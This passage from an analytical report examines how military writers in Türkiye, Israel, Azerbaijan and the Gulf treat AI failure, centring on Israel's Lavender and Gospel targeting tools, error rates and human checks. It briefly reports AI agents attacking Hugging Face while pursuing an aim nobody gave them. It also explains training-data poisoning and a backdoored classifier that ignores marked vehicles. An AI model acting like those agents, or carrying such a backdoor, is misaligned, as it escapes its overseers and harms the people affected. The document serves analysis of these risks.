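The gap that Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir described has therefore narrowed. Turkish authors now have theories of risk, legal arguments and detailed descriptions of Turkish drones, but they still lack published accounts of cases in which a named Turkish system went wrong, and why. The armed forces and Baykar could supply these accounts, and Sözübir's remark about joystick interventions suggests that such cases exist.

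### Superintelligence in the Academy's volume

The Turkish Academy of Sciences and two foundations published *Artificial Intelligence and National Technology Reflections* (Arslan, Taşdelen and colleagues, 2026), a book of more than 600 pages. One chapter is titled "Evolution of Artificial Intelligence from Traditional to Super Intelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every mental task. Other chapters cover defence applications and discuss deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI safety together.

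The index suggests what the contributors consider important. It has no entry for superintelligence, misalignment or loss of control, though "Artificial Super Intelligence" appears in the list of abbreviations. The entries for human oversight refer to the chapters on defence and autonomous weapons, while the three entries for adversarial attacks all refer to other chapters. The index is only a rough guide, because a contributor may describe a danger without using its usual name.

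Ercan Öztemel, an industrial engineer who co-wrote the chapter on superintelligence, had touched on the subject in an earlier book from the Academy, *Yapay Zekâ ve İnsanlığın Geleceği* (Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity, 2020). He treats systems that would rule humankind as a dream some people entertain, and contrasts it with a realistic, scientific view. But he also expects machines to improve themselves continuously and even do research. Within perhaps five to ten years, he writes, robots and computer systems will talk to each other, pursue common aims and teach one another.

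Those abilities are useful in a factory, but they can also contribute to a loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages and worked towards a shared aim that nobody had given them, which shows that machines can cause trouble without ruling humankind. Öztemel foresees cyberattacks, the loss of privacy and robots that misbehave in society, but he does not connect that misbehaviour to machines that change themselves.

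Selçuk Bayraktar, the engineer behind the Bayraktar drones, wrote a foreword to the 2026 volume as chairman of both partner foundations. He calls AI "nothing more than a statistical prediction algorithm unaware of its own existence" and concludes that human will must direct it. He also accuses powerful technology companies of treating war, peace and human life as optimisation problems, and calls for a strong ethical framework.

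A system can be misaligned without being self-aware, although his description may reassure anyone who fears a machine with ambitions of its own. The software in Puscas's surveillance drone, which kept reporting the same truck, is also a statistical algorithm with no self-awareness. It is misaligned because its designers gave it the wrong optimisation problem to solve.

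## Israel: AI-assisted targeting and the argument over reliability

Anonymous Israeli officers have told journalists a great deal about how two AI targeting programs went wrong, whereas Turkish writers describe their country's drones in detail but rarely mention a particular mistake. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender suggests people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the most serious allegations. Both programs became widely known during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 250. By December 2024 Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 dead in the territory, a figure that does not separate civilians from fighters.

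Both programs are decision-support systems and do not fire weapons, so the dispute is about how good their suggestions are and what people do with them.

### From data to target

In 2024, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the programs. By its account, Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Gospel outputs coordinates, for example of a tunnel or a rocket. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's list of places and people to attack.

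*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) gives a similar outline. Gospel suggests which objects an analyst should research. The analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

Descriptions of Lavender differ much more. The IDF call it a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call interviewed six intelligence officers for their investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024). The officers describe a classifier that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. They say officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

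Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and concluded that it described Lavender or a closely related system. The method is called "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers label known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm learns which features the militants share, such as belonging to the same chat groups, and flags other people who have them. Because the unlabelled people include both civilians and undiscovered militants, engineers cannot calculate the rate of false alarms directly from the training data. Someone has to check a sample of the people the software has flagged.

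### Ninety per cent and twenty seconds

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists.

This figure is more informative than the "95% accurate" of a sales brochure, because it measures the share of marked people who were marked correctly. But the sample was small, and if it contained 300 people, the true share could easily be between about 87% and 93%. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes, and a sample of 300 would be consistent with roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

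Even that may be too favourable. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300. Yet *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier +972 Magazine investigation, reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, which could explain the difference, but only if the software missed hardly anyone. It seems more likely that errors were more frequent when the list was longest, or that the army counted people with loose ties to Hamas as militants.

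An officer whom +972 calls B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error. This check would miss any man listed by mistake. If 100 out of 1,000 names were wrong and 20 of those belonged to women, removing the women would still leave 80 civilian men on the list.

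Later investigations support parts of this account but suggest that practice varied. The Post's sources said that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

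*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units accepted a listing in Lavender as confirmation.

The twenty-second check therefore probably happened in some units, but it was not universal. The three news organisations may have shared some sources, nearly all of whom spoke anonymously. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

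### What the military says

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database", and that they use no AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. In a longer explanation, they say that neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". They also say they assess the expected civilian harm separately for every strike, and that the tools make errors less likely. They told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

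Much of this concerns what the directives require, and all of it could be true even if some units ignored the directives in the first weeks of the war, or if their commanders let them.

The denial that any software predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. The Unit 8200 officer's presentation described machine learning "for finding new terrorists", and he said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Lavender itself may be only a database, with a separate program calculating the scores. In that case the statement about Lavender would be correct, but the broader denial would not.

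The military's language about Gospel has also changed. In November 2023 its spokesperson said Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had boasted that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 in a day. The IDF now say neither tool generates targets. They may simply have started to reserve the word "target" for a site that an officer has approved.

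The military has published neither an average review time nor an error rate for either tool, so its claim that the tools reduce errors is as hard to verify as the allegations against them.

### Wrong outputs, low thresholds and hurried checks

Suppose Lavender marks a civil defence worker, an analyst approves the name, and an air strike kills the worker at home. The death could have at least three causes, though critics might blame "the AI".

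Lavender's output may have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained the software said the training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The software would then have learned to look for people who communicate like civil defence workers. Errors also arise when a militant gives his phone to a son or brother.

War can also change how well a feature identifies militants. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, published a book that year describing a similar "target machine". He lists frequent changes of phone or address among the features that could raise a person's score. Such habits might single out a militant in peacetime, but by late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had been forced from their homes, so a change of address was little evidence of militancy. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender used these features or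 whether engineers adjusted it. If it used them without adjustment, that would be a failure of robustness, while the wrong labels would be a malfunction. Engineers could address both by correcting the labels, dropping misleading features and checking a fresh sample.

Better engineering would not have saved the man if the software gave him a low score and somebody lowered the threshold to include him. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose that 20,000 people score above 80, and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, of whom only half are militants. The share of correct names on the whole list falls to

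(18,000 + 5,000) ÷ 30,000 ≈ 77%.

The ranking is no worse than before, but the earlier check of several hundred names no longer describes the list.

People also set the limit on how many bystanders a strike could endanger, so even a flawless classifier would not have lowered it. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful.

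Decisions like these need to be addressed in the chain of command. The army could require a senior officer and a lawyer to approve any lower threshold, and require a new sample check before anyone acts on the longer list. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to a program that tracks targets to their homes, on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

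The third possible cause is that the analyst did not look properly. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have given every name an hour in a little over two weeks. Checks of that length would have slowed the bombing considerably, but the estimate suggests that the army chose to check so quickly and was not simply forced to.

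Analysts would need more time, access to the raw intelligence and permission to reject a recommendation. Their superiors would need to know where a recommendation came from, but former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between algorithms' findings and people's. A second officer would also need separate evidence. In the 2026 war with Iran, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's data unit, said approvingly that everyone now has "the same system with the same data" (Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*). This helps units coordinate, but two people who look at the same wrong record will probably make the same mistake.

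Making a targeting system more accurate can lead people to check it less. B. said that officers checked Lavender's output at first and stopped once they saw that it was usually right. If Lavender had been more accurate, they might have stopped sooner.

Sariel's book calls people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, although he expected them to keep making the final decision. The Pakistani engineers who spoke of "purposeful friction" wanted such a bottleneck. Israel had a large air force and a long list of people it wanted to kill, so a slow check delayed more strikes than it would in Pakistan.

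### An experiment on trust

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting program and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", or reluctance to rely on a machine. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially clear when many civilians were at risk, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

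Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, complains that lawyers often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. The criticism is fair, and the experiment is some of the best evidence available. But it measured how willing people were to approve a strike, and a cautious person may still fail to notice which recommendations are wrong. The participants also did not have a superior shouting for more targets, whereas B. says he did.

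The experiment and the officers' accounts can both be right. +972's sources say the army told them to treat Lavender's choices as orders. An officer who distrusted the software would still have had to obey, so training officers to be sceptical would have changed little unless the army withdrew that instruction.

Explanations made soldiers less averse to the machine's advice and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful in evaluating it. That is an improvement if the advice is correct, but the effect needs another test. Researchers could repeat the experiment with wrong recommendations that come with plausible explanations.

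### Reliability in Israel's legal position

In 2024 Israel sent the UN its views on autonomous weapons. It treats control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability as legal or practical matters separate from the primary rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), such as bans on particular weapons and the rules on choosing targets. Israel says these concepts may have "a practical meaning in the implementation of IHL", but thinks it would be a mistake to treat them as rules or base prohibitions on them. It adds that no rule of international law requires "human control" over weapons, and that existing law is sufficient.

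Israel and Russia both object to reliability as a legal category. Russia wants to keep the word out of the talks, but Israel accepts that reliability can matter when a commander applies the law.

Israel's 2025 reply on military AI in general lists steps that states should take. States should carry out legal reviews, and senior officials should oversee systems whose use could have grave consequences. Personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and the systems should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Israel has endorsed the US-led Political Declaration and presents its list as common ground among states, so the list does not describe what the IDF do.

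The list has an advantage over a conventional weapons review because it applies legal review to "military AI capabilities" in general, which could include Lavender even though Lavender is not a weapon. But it does not mention testing or error rates, and the word "appropriate" lets each state decide how much care is enough.

### A lawful tool and an unlawful attack

Israel has good reasons to oppose a fixed standard of reliability. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common real targets are, so a single pass mark would mean little. A strict standard might also rule out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the people it assists. B. defended Lavender on these grounds, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

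But the law also regulates each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the IDF's own procedures require feasible precautions. An attacker cannot decide which checks are needed without some idea of how often its targeting information is wrong.

If 60% of the people on a list are militants, an analyst could lawfully use it to decide whose calls to study first. No rule prohibits the list itself, but a commander who bombed everyone on it would be ignoring a large, known risk of killing civilians by mistake. How reliable a tool must be therefore depends on what people do with it and what further checks they can make. A 10% error rate may be acceptable when people use the tool to start an investigation, but it is much harder to defend if they act on the results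 without further checks when another hour's work would reveal many of the errors.

Lavender's 90% also covered only whether people belonged to Hamas, not whether they still carried the phone that the army was tracking or were at home when the bomb fell. If each of those three things is true 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are true only 73% of the time. Kingsley describes a strike in November 2023 on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Officers had last checked where he was seven hours earlier. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

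Misidentification can also make a strike disproportionate. Suppose an air force bombs 1,000 homes, each with one marked man and ten civilians, and kills everyone inside. If 10% of the marked men are civilians too, the civilian toll rises only from 10,000 to 10,100, so a commander who counts only the expected bystanders would barely notice the problem. But 100 of the strikes have killed 1,100 civilians and no fighters.

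The IDF's estimates of bystanders could be badly wrong as well. Kingsley reports that officers often used a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level. The officers assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the rest of its sector. On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a house in the Zeitoun neighbourhood while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed, the model would have put four people in the house. Two surviving brothers say that 52 were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

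Phones without power or a network made the estimates worse. From that month on, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Eleven officers told The New York Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. The military therefore had little chance of finding out how often the model was wrong. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model, but said its methods complied with the law.

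Dorsey, Bo, Bode and colleagues (2025) connect such problems to Article 57 in their own submission to the UN, in *Views of members of the scientific community and civil society*. They argue that governments tend to treat errors in decision-support software as harmless on the assumption that a person will catch them, although the software's speed and complexity make errors harder to catch. They present no measurements, but the officers describe the same mechanism in their accounts of Gaza.

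Israel's distinction between a legal rule and a practical matter is therefore defensible, but reliability still matters, because the commander who orders each strike has to decide how far to trust the intelligence. If the Post's sources are right, senior Israeli commanders could not even tell which of their intelligence came from an algorithm.

### Too many lawful targets

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem are more worried about software that works. IHL permits an army to attack enemy fighters but does not require it to attack all of them. In the past, armies spared many lawful targets because they could not find them. If analysts used to identify 100 targets a year and software now suggests 50 a day, that limit disappears, and an army can cause far more destruction without breaking the law. They offer this as a theoretical argument, and Shereshevsky says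 nobody yet knows whether an army without such tools would destroy less.

They consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support software. One rule would presume a strike illegal if it is likely to harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that an enemy might respond by hiding among even more civilians.

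On 8 October 2023 the Israeli high command allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called the limit a precaution to cap the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that officers might read it as a quota. The military dropped the limit two days later so that officers could approve as many strikes as they thought lawful.

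### Opposite lessons from 7 October

Trusting AI too much can also lead a military to miss an attack. Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a major reason Hamas surprised Israel. The unit had cut Arabic specialists and made it harder for junior analysts to warn the top commanders directly. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border could not meet with those commanders in time. These critics may have personal reasons to blame Sariel, who led the reorganisation, and the failure had other causes. But their complaint is serious, because checking the software's alarms does not catch an attack that the software misses.

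The army has since expanded its use of AI. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army set up an Artificial Intelligence Division in response to the failure of 7 October, with a reserve unit that recruits experts from Israel's technology industry.

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, also favours expansion. In *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, Lorber (2026) argues that Israel should build AI into its whole chain of command, as the Pentagon is doing. Lorber's main example of generative AI is the reported use by US forces of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran. Lorber also reports Anthropic's argument that AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Lorber recommends that Israel adopt standards for responsible use, but does not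 propose a test that models should pass or discuss the risk that officers will trust them too much.

Unit 8200's experience with Arabic shows why such a test would be useful. An internal audit found that some of its language tools misunderstood slang. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell which meaning was intended. A language model that summarises thousands of calls could make the same mistake, and an officer who reads only its fluent summary would have no reason to suspect it.

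## Azerbaijan and the Gulf states: what has been published

Azerbaijan and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf have mainly been buyers of military AI. Azerbaijan bought drones from Türkiye and loitering munitions from Israel and used both in a 2020 war. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2023 to buy the Akıncı, Baykar's larger armed drone. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has imported Chinese and Turkish drones while building up its own arms industry.

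None of these governments is among the 31 states whose views on military AI the UN published in June 2025, though any of them may have replied late, as Türkiye did. Morocco, an Arab state outside the Gulf, did reply, and its *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is long enough to have a table of contents.

### Drones and AI in the 2020 Karabakh war

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days in the autumn of 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan won back much of the territory. In *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, Cai and Zhang (2025), international relations scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, attribute this to drone swarms with "AI-driven target recognition" and coordinated attacks. They give no source for that sentence, and for the one before it they cite an article titled "Beyond the Drone Hype".

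Azerbaijan's Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones mattered a great deal. They watched the battlefield, corrected artillery fire and dropped small laser-guided bombs on tanks, guns and air-defence vehicles. Azerbaijan also sent old, unpiloted An-2 biplanes towards Armenian positions to draw fire that would reveal where the air defences were. But a person steers the TB2's camera and picks its target, as the Turkish drone commander Sözübir explained.

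The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, sends video to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack. It can reportedly also home in on radar signals by itself. That mode is autonomous, but it needs only a receiver and fixed rules. The Russian general Burenok would call it automated and reserve the term AI for systems that learn.

There is no public evidence that Azerbaijan used a drone swarm in 2020. Drones in a swarm divide the work among themselves, so several drones flying at once, each with its own crew, are not a swarm. Software may have helped Azerbaijan's crews spot or follow vehicles, but the known results can be explained without it.

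Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, lists the TB2 among "autonomous systems" and later among "AI drones". The first label is partly right, since the aircraft can fly itself. Soliman directs a technology programme at the Middle East Institute in Washington and wrote the paper for a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit.

These labels affect what a buyer can learn from the war. Crews chose the targets, so Azerbaijan's success is evidence about how well trained people with good cameras do against mostly Soviet-era air defences, rather than about whether a classifier can tell a tank from a farm lorry in the mountains under fire. That evidence is also skewed, because the Defence Ministry kept releasing footage of successful strikes and had little reason to show misses. Bad weather hampered the drones late in the war, and infantry took the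 hilltop town of Shusha largely on foot.

### Three articles in fifty-one

In March 2025, President Ilham Aliyev approved a national AI strategy for 2025–2028. Caucasus Watch's *Aliyev Highlights Azerbaijan's AI Advancement and Local Military Production* reports that he has said the use of AI in the economy and daily life is "now a reality" and that he expects many Azerbaijani companies to make military products soon. AZERTAC's *Intellectual Capabilities Units established in Azerbaijani Army* reports that the Defence Ministry has set up special units for gifted conscripts under its National Defence University. Officials from SCISSS, the state service for communications and information security, have spoken at the university about AI in cybersecurity. No public Azerbaijani manual on military AI is widely known, nor are any test results for a named system.

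The National Defence University's two journals are more informative. Four issues from late 2025 to mid-2026 contain 51 articles, in Azerbaijani or English. Three articles have AI in the title, and at least two others discuss it. The latest of the three *Military Knowledge* issues, the second of 2026, has no article with AI in its title. At least six articles cover the 2020 war, from tactics to evacuating the wounded, but no title mentions errors by drones or their crews. Earlier issues and articles in Russian, which the journals also accept, may contain more.

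Nigar Abilova, a researcher at Azerbaijan's National Defence University, describes many kinds of failure in an article on digital risks to military infrastructure, published in the university's *Military Knowledge* (2025). She writes that drones and ground robots are vulnerable to malfunctions, cyberattacks and loss of control. She expects manipulated data and faulty forecasting models to cause mistakes in planning. She also names algorithmic bias and "enemy attacks" on AI models, which is probably a translation of the English "adversarial attacks".

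Her phrase for loss of control is *idarəetmənin itirilməsi*. *İdarəetmə* means steering, management or command, so she may mean a drone whose radio link has failed. Other authors in these journals use *nəzarət*, meaning supervision, when they ask for human control. Azerbaijani has separate words for the two ideas, much as Russian does.

Abilova's remedies include spare systems, resilient networks, training and using AI itself to predict and reduce threats. That protective AI needs its own safeguards, because an attacker could poison it too. She takes the US Defense Department as a model, so her list may draw more on foreign sources than on Azerbaijani experience.

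Fazil Ashumov and Anar Mikayilov, of the Military Administration Institute at Azerbaijan's National Defence University, discuss AI and information systems in the university's *Military Knowledge* (2026). They expect AI to draft operational decisions, process intelligence and control weapons automatically. They warn that badly trained algorithms or manipulated data can produce false results. They propose ethical and legal regulation in response, although someone would first have to test the software to discover that its results are false. They list a smaller human role in decisions as an advantage of AI, but later call for human supervision at every stage. They cite two national digital programmes but do not mention the AI strategy.

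Emil Gasimov, the author closest to the ministry, works in its legal department as well as at the university. He examines the law on choosing targets in *National Security and Military Sciences* (2026), from Azerbaijan's National Defence University. He writes that AI may not always distinguish civilian from military objects, and that it remains an open question who is responsible if an algorithm plays the main part in choosing a target. He notes that international organisations therefore consider human control important, and reports that this view has wide support among lawyers.

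Gasimov mentions a rule in the armed forces' service regulations that soldiers must carry out only lawful orders. Someone who obeys a plainly unlawful order may be liable along with the person who gave it. The rule is a valuable safeguard against criminal commanders but gives little protection against software errors. If software mislabels a bus as an army lorry, neither the officer who orders the strike nor the soldier who carries it out will see anything unlawful in the order.

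He also says that drones and precision weapons helped Azerbaijan identify targets quickly and accurately in 2020. He cites only the Geneva Conventions of 1949 in that paragraph, which support his legal point that each attack needs a justification but are not evidence of how accurate the drones were.

The same issue of the National Defence University's journal contains an English-language article on drones and AI by Murodbek Atadjanov and Odillslomid Anarboev. They want people to take part in all critical military decisions and call for safety protocols against algorithmic errors. The article is mostly a summary of Western books, and the journal accepted it six days after receiving it. Elsewhere in the issue, Asad Rustamov and four colleagues analyse the reliability of a camshaft, and someone could study the reliability of a target classifier in a similar way.

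### Principles, investment and EDGE

Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority has published AI ethics principles that include reliability and safety. In 2024 the UAE issued an AI charter that covers safety and human oversight. Both are general national documents, and it is unclear whether either binds the armed forces. The Saudi principles give an officer no way to judge, for example, how many false alarms from a surveillance drone are too many.

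Soliman writes about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates almost entirely in terms of money and alliances. He describes a $40 billion Saudi fund for AI and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati government. He argues that both states keep close ties with the United States and China to secure technology from each. He recommends that the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab monarchies, develop common "AI security protocols", but does not say what they should contain. He also warns in general terms about algorithmic bias and accidental escalation, but gives no Gulf examples.

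EDGE, a state-owned group founded in 2019, makes most of the UAE's own weapons. Cai and Zhang write that after the UAE imported drone technology from Türkiye and China, EDGE rapidly applied the acquired algorithms to ground robots, patrol boats and air defence. Their source is a news report from February 2022, but the first Turkish armed drones were not reported to have reached the UAE until that September, so the claim about Türkiye is doubtful.

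The claim also makes reuse sound easier than it is. Engineers can use the same programming tools for a drone and a ground robot, but a classifier trained on aerial pictures has learned what vehicles look like from above. A ground robot's camera shows them from the side, sometimes partly hidden by walls, so the classifier needs new training pictures and new tests before it can be used there.

Research institutes in the region publish on military AI. Sherif Shaaban Mabrouk surveys its uses and difficulties in *Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Challenges*, published in a journal of the Arab Center, a Doha research institute. He expects AI to change military jobs, especially how people and machines work together. A publication from Riyadh discusses failure more fully.

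### Ahmad on humans leaving the loop

The International Institute for Iranian Studies, known as Rasanah, is based in Riyadh. In *Warfare in the Age of AI*, published in the institute's journal, Ahmad (2025) asks what role people will keep in war. He covers China, the United States, Russia, France, Iran, North Korea and, more briefly, other countries, but never mentions Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The officers he quotes are American or Israeli. The article is therefore weak evidence of what Saudi officers think, though it is good evidence of what a Saudi-based institute considers worth printing.

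Ahmad divides autonomous weapons into three commonly used categories. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, one with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it, and one with humans out of the loop has no oversight. He says no country has fielded the third kind. That is debatable, since Israel has for decades sold the Harpy, which attacks radars without an operator's approval. He also writes that algorithms in missile defence choose weapons and firing times "without human intervention", though a crew may still be able to switch the system off.

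He gives several reasons why commanders hesitate to hand control to software. They cannot follow how it reaches a decision. Developers have not trained it for many unexpected situations, and he cites a US Marine Corps security system that failed to detect lightly camouflaged people. A machine that assigns high confidence to its information would also fire where a human pilot or battery commander with doubts might not. This last point is among his best, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion.

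Ahmad explains that an enemy can poison training data by adding false examples, altering the features a model learns from or changing the labels, and that false material could arrive through public sites such as Wikipedia or LinkedIn. He wants armed forces to build their own databanks. These would make it easier to check where each picture came from, but not whether an insider had mislabelled it. They would also do little for a country that buys a finished model and never trains it.

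His evidence is often weak. He says that Israeli, Aegis and Patriot air defences hit or fired at the wrong objects in the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. One of the two articles he cites is from December 2023. The other, which he dates to April 2023, appears to be a report on a Patriot accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriots did shoot down friendly aircraft in that war, so the danger is real, but neither article is evidence of what happened in 2025. Earlier he credits Israel's air defences with an "extremely low failure rate" against Iran but gives no figure. He also counts Habsora and Gospel as two Israeli systems, although they are two names for the same one.

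Ahmad ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He thinks it is "perhaps half a decade" away and finds some comfort in the delay, because leaders could use the time to negotiate. He treats AGI mainly as a deadline for diplomacy and does not say what it would do in a headquarters or how it might go wrong.

He is not hopeful about that diplomacy. Neither side can see how good the other's AI is, so each may assume it is ahead and be tempted to strike first. He thinks rivals will hold back only when they can see each other's capabilities fairly clearly.

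### What a buyer can find out

Buyers also cannot judge products clearly, even when they are on good terms with the seller. Ahmad complains that Palantir, an American software company, and other suppliers demonstrate their products in a calm setting against a predictable, inferior enemy. The seller also chooses which demonstration to show.

Suppose a drone's software correctly identifies 80% of targets. In a demonstration with ten targets, the chance that it gets all of them right is

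0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

If the maker films ten such demonstrations, the chance that at least one is perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ ≈ 68%.

The customer may then watch a film in which the software makes no mistakes, although it misses one target in five. The film is accurate but omits the other nine attempts, which the customer needed to know about.

Baykar, the maker, also hears about more accidents than any one customer does. Soliman reports that the TB2 had flown over a million hours by the end of 2024 and that more than a dozen countries operate it. If a fault appeared once in 50,000 hours and every operator reported its problems, Baykar would know of about 20 cases. A country that had flown 10,000 hours would have an 82% chance of never having seen the fault, and might believe it did not exist. Customers could pool their records, but each would have to reveal its drones' limitations to the others.

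A buyer can still learn a good deal from its own tests without seeing the maker's data. Suppose the maker promises that the software detects 95% of vehicles, based on tests at the maker's own range, but the buyer tests it in a dust storm and it finds only 40 of 50. If the promised rate held in dust, a result that bad would occur less than once in 5,000 such tests. Fifty trials are therefore enough to reveal a large loss of robustness, but far too few to measure rare errors.

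The buyer's tests would probably also miss sabotage. If someone trained the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, it would do well in every test that didn't include such a vehicle. An inspector would have a better chance of finding the sabotage with access to the training pictures, but a supplier may treat them as a trade secret. The buyer would also have to repeat its tests after every software update.

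Parties to Additional Protocol I must review the weapons they buy, as well as those they develop, under Article 36. The Gulf monarchies have joined the Protocol, but Azerbaijan has not. A Saudi lawyer reviewing a Turkish drone may therefore need figures that only the manufacturer has to judge its error rate. The UAE has the figures for weapons that EDGE makes itself, but export customers have to ask for them.

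Cai and Zhang point out that local data can be valuable to countries that import AI. They mean data for training, but it is just as useful for checking a supplier's claims. Azerbaijan has combat footage from Karabakh, and the Gulf states can film vehicles in their own heat and dust. These countries would have to withhold some of that footage from the manufacturer, because a good score on footage used to train the software proves very little.

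## Whether failure, misalignment and loss of control appear in these writings

Military writers in all of these countries describe AI going wrong, but almost none describe a system that works as built and pursues the wrong goal. The table sorts their public writing by the five kinds of failure. "In detail" means that at least one text explains how the failure comes about or sets out a specific remedy. "Named only" means that a text mentions the failure, or a general remedy such as testing, without explaining it. "Not found" means that the available texts don't mention the failure, which doesn't prove that the military ignores it. Brackets show the type of source for each mark.

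| Country | Malfunction | Weak performance in new conditions | Adversarial attack | Misuse or misplaced trust | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Named only (UN papers) | In detail (defence researchers) | Named only (journal, UN papers) | In detail (journal) | Named only, for future machines (journal) |
| India | Named only (official framework) | Named only (official framework) | In detail (think tank) | In detail (think tanks) | Not found |
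| Pakistan | Named only (UN reply) | In detail (interviews) | Named only (UN reply, interviews) | In detail (UN reply) | Not found |
| Türkiye | In detail (officer's article) | Named only (officer's and academic's articles) | Named only (UN reply) | In detail (officer's article) | Named only (academic's article) |
| Israel | In detail (officers via press) | In detail (officers via press) | Not found | In detail (officers via press, experiment) | Not found |
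| Azerbaijan | Named only (journal) | Not found | Named only (journal) | Not found | Not found |
| Gulf states | Named only (national principles, think tank) | In detail (think tank) | In detail (think tank) | Not found | Not found |

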